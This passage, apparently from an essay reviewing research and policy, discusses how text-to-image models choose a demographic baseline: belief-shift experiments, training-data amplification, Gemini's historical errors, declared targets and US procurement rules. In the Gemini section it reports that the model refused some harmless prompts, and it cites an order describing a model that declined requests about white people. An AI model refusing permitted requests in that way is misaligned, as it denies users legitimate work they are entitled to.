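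The other experiments were similar. One compared six white professionals with six people of different races, and two examined beliefs about beards and head coverings among people from the Middle East. The results followed the same pattern, except that the six white professionals did not significantly raise estimates. The team registered the experiments in advance, which limited its freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

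The effect was about the same whether the team told participants the images came from AI or from an artist. This is somewhat surprising because people tend to consider AI fairly objective, as Messingschlager and Appel (2026) note in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*. The result suggests that an AI label alone would not prevent the images from influencing viewers.

These results do not show that the mixed images made people's beliefs more accurate. A lower estimate counted as less biased, whatever the true percentage was. If 70% of a profession were men and viewers already knew this, an evenly mixed set could make their estimates less accurate. Participants also gave their answers immediately after seeing the images, so the experiments did not measure how long the effect lasted.

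*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar effect with a different task. Participants repeatedly looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, they saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. The images appeared three at a time for a second and a half, about as long as people look at a picture while scrolling.

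The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment replicated the finding, but Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long the effect lasts.

Images may have less influence on deeper associations. In three experiments, Sim and colleagues simulated an image generator, then used the speed at which participants sorted words to measure how strongly they associated men with brilliance. Stereotypical images of 12 occupations did not strengthen the association compared with pictures of objects. Images that reversed the stereotypes weakened it by 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.13 in the second, which was not significant. In the third, the difference was slightly in the other direction. The average reduction across the three was about 0.11, with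 a margin of error of 0.12, so there may be no effect.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the other experiments. Six pictures of male accountants may change someone's estimate of how many accountants are men without changing their view of men and women in general. The estimate matters more for which mix looks appropriate, because participants' preferences followed their estimates in the experiment by Richter and colleagues.

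### Current beliefs as a standard

A developer could use such surveys to set a model's default mix of people, for example by showing the share of women that users believe is realistic. But the images might then help maintain the beliefs they were based on. Suppose women make up 40% of an occupation and most people think the figure is 20%. A model that drew 20% women would satisfy users and give them no reason to change their minds. A model that drew 40% might correct the mistake over time, but many users would at first find the images inappropriate.

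The problem is worse if a model is already skewed. If years of mostly male images lowered people's estimate of the share of women to 10%, people in a new survey might consider 10% appropriate. The developer could then cite users' preferences to defend a skew that the model had helped create.

The loop could also run in the other direction. Participants in Richter and colleagues' experiment believed that 80% of CEOs were men but preferred a share of about 66%. If a model's images showed 66% men, people's estimates might fall towards that figure, and their preferred share might then move closer to parity. The images would drift towards balance even if the real share of women among CEOs never changed.

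No study has yet followed such a loop over time, and the experiments on exposure measured only its first step. Some evidence suggests that images can also change preferences directly. In the policy survey by Sim and colleagues, women who had seen only images of objects most often chose accurate numbers, while women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical images most often chose equal numbers. Men's choices did not change significantly. But the images did not significantly affect how acceptable participants rated each policy, so the shift among women needs replication.

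Researchers could tell some participants the official figures before they choose a picture, which would help show whether people want accuracy or prefer what is familiar. If their choices shifted to match the official figures, developers would have a reason to use statistics instead of current beliefs. If their choices did not change, the apparent preference for reality would be mainly a preference for what people are used to seeing.

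## The choice of a baseline

Viewers' current beliefs are only one possible baseline. Others are equal shares for every group, the makeup of a real population, the training data, the historical record, deliberate over-representation of some groups, and a target that the user sets. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is judged to be biased. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that about 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion drew were women. That is 40 percentage points below parity and 15 points below women's share of all the training pictures of engineers, but equal to their share of the pictures of engineers whose captions do not mention gender.

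### Sets and single pictures

In a picture of one doctor, the share of women is either 0 or 100%, and both are as far from parity as possible. A developer can therefore balance only the chance that each new picture shows a woman. A user who needs a single picture may still get a male doctor from a balanced model, as they would from a model that never generates women.

Users who see only a few pictures may also reasonably suspect a bias that does not exist. If each picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman, four independent pictures show two of each only 37.5% of the time, and one user in 16 gets four men.

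Parity, proportional representation and comparisons with the training data apply mainly to sets of pictures. The main exception is a picture of a group, which can be balanced by itself. For some prompts, each picture can also be right or wrong on its own. For example, a picture of George Washington as a woman is historically inaccurate regardless of what other pictures the model produces.

One picture of a male engineer is plausible, so the concern about a skewed default is the combined effect of many users publishing similar pictures.

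### Parity and proportional representation

A parity baseline requires no data. The target is the same in every country and year, and past discrimination in hiring can't influence it. Parity also makes prompts easy to compare, since a gap of 30 points means the same for nurses as for firefighters.

The main difficulty with parity is that the target depends on which groups somebody chooses to list. White people should make up 25% of the pictures under BiasIG's four racial categories, but 14% under the FairFace classifier's seven. Equality alone doesn't determine which figure to use. Parity can also misinform viewers. If women hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, pictures that show equal numbers of women and men may suggest that the imbalance has disappeared.

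Proportional representation avoids that mistake. It also has some public support, since participants in the surveys described earlier tended to prefer realistic proportions to equal ones. But a real population is partly a product of unequal treatment, so a model that copies it may help make the effects of that treatment look natural.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) accepts population statistics as a possible target for occupations but not for the prompts "a person suspected of a crime" or "someone struggling financially". US arrest records and poverty rates exist, but the paper argues that these figures reflect systemic factors, such as policing patterns, and are not an appropriate target. Its system uses equal shares of six skin types for such prompts.

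That reason seems to apply beyond crime and poverty, because workforce figures also reflect hiring patterns. The likely harm may be a better reason to treat the cases differently. Images of engineers that matched the workforce might discourage some women from the profession, while images of suspects that matched arrest records could make viewers more suspicious of an entire group. On this view, accuracy is one consideration among several, and how much it matters depends on the prompt.

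Supporters of proportional representation must also choose a population. The judgment of one model's images of critical-care doctors depended on whether they were compared with qualified specialists or trainees. The population can also be local or worldwide. A local baseline would give users pictures that resemble their surroundings, but a user in Oslo may be illustrating a story set in Accra. A worldwide baseline doesn't require guessing the location, but it matches almost no actual place.

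### Deliberate over-representation

A developer could also show a group more often than either parity or official statistics would suggest. The argument for this starts from evidence that images can change beliefs. If most people underestimate the share of women in an occupation, pictures with the actual share might correct that belief slowly, and pictures with a larger share might correct it faster.

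Over-representation can also make small groups visible. A group with a 1% share would appear in only 18% of sets of 20 pictures. Raising its share to 5% would increase that to 64%.

The strongest objection is that the pictures would be inaccurate on purpose. Someone would have to decide which groups to favour, by how much and for how long, and Sim and colleagues' experiments with pictures that reverse stereotypes offer little guidance on these choices. Viewers who trusted such pictures might also conclude that a real inequality no longer exists. Hardly anyone in the same team's policy survey supported this approach.

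An outsider also can't tell from the images alone whether a pattern comes from a corrective policy or an accident. For example, OpenAI may or may not have intended DALL-E 3 to draw so many female critical-care doctors.

### The training data and the amplification paradox

Comparing a model's output with its training data can show whether the model adds to a skew in the data or only repeats it. This is useful even though hardly anyone would argue that users should see the same mix of people as in a collection of web pictures. Seshadri and colleagues point out that comparisons with training data and with real-world statistics answer fundamentally different questions. The first concerns how the model uses its data, and the second concerns how well the data and the model together reflect reality.

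The team studied two versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 1.5, whose training pictures and captions are public. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, and used CLIP to label the sex of the people in both sets. With *G* as the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* as the percentage in the training pictures:

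Amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

For engineers, *G* is 10 and *T* is 25, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, version 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by an average of 12.57 points.

This is puzzling, because a model learns to reproduce its training data and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the biases in it. Seshadri and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the prompts and training captions were worded. Their prompts left gender out, but 59.5% of the captions mentioned it. People also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, gender words appeared in the captions for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones.

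Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. Removing the images whose captions contain gender words leaves about six women and 56 men, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that draws 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic" would seem to amplify the skew by ten percentage points compared with the full set, but it would match the images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

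Captions and prompts can also refer to different kinds of people. Training captions with the word "president" often described the head of a company or an association, while the model drew heads of state. The team therefore repeated the comparison using the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. The table shows the results for version 1.4, with separate columns for two of the four prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
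|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

The two adjustments together removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder differed significantly from zero for two of the four prompts, including the portrait prompt.

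In a final test, the team used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. The figure is low partly because the model follows instructions well. When a caption mentioned gender, the generated person's gender matched that of the person in the training picture 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. Captions without gender words are a better test, and they averaged 2.05 points. Both averages were significantly above zero.

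These results cast doubt on strong claims of amplification, but they don't show that the model matches its training data for every occupation. The team left out occupations whose skew changed direction, such as one with mostly women in the training pictures and mostly men in the output. Such a reversal could be a large departure from the data.

The survey by Smith and colleagues cites engineers as a case of amplification without explaining that the 25% share of women in the training pictures combines two groups. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions mention gender, and 10% in pictures whose captions do not. The training data therefore contain several possible baselines, and the researcher has to justify choosing one.

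A user who types "engineer" still gets pictures of men nine times out of ten, but the likely remedy changes. If the problem were exaggeration by the network, developers would need to change how it learns. Because much of the gap comes from mismatched wording, Seshadri and colleagues suggest collecting or rewriting captions so that they resemble the prompts people type.

### Gemini and the historical record

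The historical record may seem the obvious baseline for a prompt about the past. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini app departed from that record in February 2024, producing pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google stopped the app from generating images of people within about three weeks of introducing the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to avoid known problems with such tools, including violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to work for users all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity.

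Raghavan identified two mistakes. The tuning to show a range of people did not account for prompts that "should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. He added that Google had not wanted the app to refuse pictures of any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

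In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, 2024). He promised changes, including better testing and a stricter launch process.

Raghavan's account implies different baselines for different prompts. A general prompt should produce variety, a specific request should produce what the user named, and a historical prompt should produce accurate pictures. Most people would probably accept this division, but Raghavan did not answer the hardest question, which is how much variety a general prompt should produce and in what proportions. He also gave no error rates, so his account doesn't show how common the inaccurate pictures were.

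Accuracy is easy to judge for the American founding fathers, whose identities are known, but much harder for a prompt such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić built a benchmark from prompts of this kind by combining 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. They generated ten images per prompt with each of three open models, 30,000 in total.

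No historical source gives the sex and race of the people who did each activity in each period. The team therefore asked GPT-4o, a language model, to estimate a plausible breakdown, and compared its estimates with FairFace's labels for the images. The estimates for cooking and dining were mostly women until the 20th century, but the open model FLUX.1 over-represented men. For education in the 17th and 18th centuries, the estimates were mostly men, but FLUX.1 generated more women. All three image models generally over-represented white people, though less so for the 21st century.

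The team checked the estimates against published statistics for only three of the 20 activity categories: education, agriculture and work. GPT-4o's average error was 4.64 percentage points, the lowest of four language models. But the statistics began in the 19th century and were broken down by continent instead of race. The test therefore provides little evidence that the estimates are accurate for race, or for the 17th and 18th centuries, where a substitute for real data is most needed. GPT-4o may also have learned some of the same stereotypes as the image models, in which case comparing the models' images with its estimates would not reveal them.

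The labels for the images are uncertain too. Stable Diffusion XL generated 93% of its 17th-century scenes in the style of engravings, but the classifier FairFace was trained on photographs. A second classifier, DeepFace, gave the same race label as FairFace for 91% of a sample, but both could make the same mistakes on an engraved face. With ten images per prompt, chance also creates apparent errors. Even if a model and GPT-4o both had a true share of 50% men, the study's method would on average report men as over-represented by about six points and under-represented by about six points.

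The prompts do not name a place either. A farmer in the 17th century could be Chinese, French or Peruvian, so even a perfect historical record would not give a single answer. Objects are simpler to judge, because a smartphone in a picture of the 1950s is wrong wherever the scene takes place. The benchmark also tests for such anachronisms, and its automatic method matched the majority judgment of human raters on 75% of images.

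De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe a dilemma between showing the past accurately and repeating narratives that exclude some groups, and they do not present their estimates as the correct way to depict the past. They also mention research suggesting that users accept diversity more readily when its context is clear and authentic. A caption that identifies a mixed cast as a modern interpretation, for example, might prevent viewers from mistaking it for a historical claim.

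### Stating a target and setting a limit

Choosing a baseline does not determine how close a model must come to it. Smith and colleagues use the term "target fairness" for research that only measures the distance from an ideal, and "threshold fairness" for research that also sets a pass/fail limit. Target fairness research is more common.

A target alone is enough for exploring a problem or comparing models. Smith and colleagues argue that a threshold is also needed when someone claims that a model is fair, for example to certify it or approve its release. Without a threshold, a team could reduce a gap from 40 points to 30 and call the model fair. Smith and colleagues recommend setting the threshold before the test and allowing for sampling and labelling errors.

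Suppose the target is 50% women and the limit is five points either way. If 52% of 1,500 images show women, the 95% interval is about 49% to 55%, so the model passes. With the same share in 160 images, the interval is 44% to 60%, and the result is inconclusive. A rule that passed every model without a significant difference from the target would pass the model even on the smaller sample, which would reward developers for testing fewer images.

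The limit needs a justification as much as the target does. Smith and colleagues name INFELM, by Jin and colleagues, as one of the clearest examples of threshold fairness. All nine models passed its 20% limit for sex, but at least one would have failed a 2% limit. Target and threshold fairness can also be hard to tell apart. The survey lists Naik and Nushi's audit, with its five-point band around workforce figures, as target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another.

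The survey also calls the targets "largely undefended". Choosing either equal shares or official statistics as a target involves a value judgement, and either can conflict with other goals. A developer can meet a numerical target and still serve a group badly. For example, half of the doctors a model depicts could be women while requests for older women fail. The survey therefore recommends that researchers explain their choice of target and the trade-offs it involves.

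### Letting the user declare the target

Nizam and Davis let the user set the target instead of fixing a single one. It can be equal shares, the makeup of a real population or any other mix. If the user wants statistics, a language model looks for them and returns percentages, sources and a confidence score. The software then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the images among those prompts. It also records the target so others can compare it with the result.

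The system assigns a fixed number of images to each group instead of adding a general request for diversity. The team compared it with three earlier methods on 30 occupations, using a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion. The target was an equal split between light, medium and dark skin. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the target and observed shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 0.67 means everyone is in one group.

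| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Declared target | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

Two of the earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made the mix less equal than no intervention. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so models respond more strongly to a request for dark skin. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern for female mechanics.

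Two problems make the exact errors in the table less certain. First, without intervention, one light skin type made up 69% of the people in high-status jobs, and the two darkest types made up less than 2%. By the paper's own formula, those shares give an error of at least 0.22, not 0.179. Second, the system worked with racial or ethnic groups for occupations, while the test measured skin tone. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the two do not correspond exactly. The reduction is large enough that neither problem is likely to reverse the main result, and deviation from equal shares also fell on average in the three other models they tested.

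Fixed quotas work less well for small sets of pictures, because even the quota closest to the declared target can exclude a small group completely. In the paper's example, the language model returns a target for doctors of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. With rounding to the nearest whole number, every set of four pictures has two White doctors, one Asian, one other and no Black doctors. Drawing each picture at random from the same target would include at least one Black doctor in about 21% of sets.

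The best argument for a declared target is that it makes a hidden choice visible. A textbook publisher and a novelist may have good reasons to want different mixes, and neither has to accept the developer's view of fairness. But users can also declare a target that excludes a group, a misuse that Nizam and Davis recognise is possible. Their test of extreme targets, which put most or all of the images in one group, confirmed that the method can produce such sets.

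The language model's statistics may also be wrong even when it is confident, and the words added to the prompt may change clothes or settings as well as skin tone, which the team did not test. The proposal still needs a default, because many users will never set a target and the developer must decide what they see. For occupations, this system usually defaults to worldwide statistics where they are available.

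### Government rules on neutrality

Choosing a baseline has become a political issue in the United States. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races.

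The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity when users want factual information. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as including the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

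Google had already accepted that its historical pictures were wrong, so the two sides agree on that part of the complaint. A general prompt such as "an engineer" is harder because it has no factual answer. If neutrality means leaving the model alone, its output will largely follow the training data, including the habit of mentioning gender only when it is unusual. If neutrality means accuracy, the developer must adjust the model to match some population. Both approaches depend on a choice of baseline, which the order does not specify.

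The order's rules also apply only to models that generate natural-language responses, even though several of its examples concern images. The order left other models to later guidance. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, provided that guidance in December. Agencies buying image generators must use it "where practicable" when deciding which documents to require from the seller. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

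For language models, sellers must provide basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also request the system prompt and the results of bias tests. The order allows sellers to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such material. A declared target like the one Nizam and Davis propose might therefore be easier to defend than hidden tuning, even if both produced the same pictures.

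Agencies have since begun to apply the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its contracts in May. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause that included "unbiased AI principles", and companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The agency issued a final version after adopting some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). In October, the Pentagon issued guidance supporting the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

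Critics object to both the order's aim and its enforcement. A commentary from the think tank Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's emphasis on preventing unlawful discrimination, and questions what it means in practice for a company to be free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, criticises the budget office for letting sellers evaluate their own products. Self-evaluation is a bigger problem without an agreed baseline, because one seller could test its model's images of engineers against parity and another against workforce figures, and both could report that their models were unbiased.
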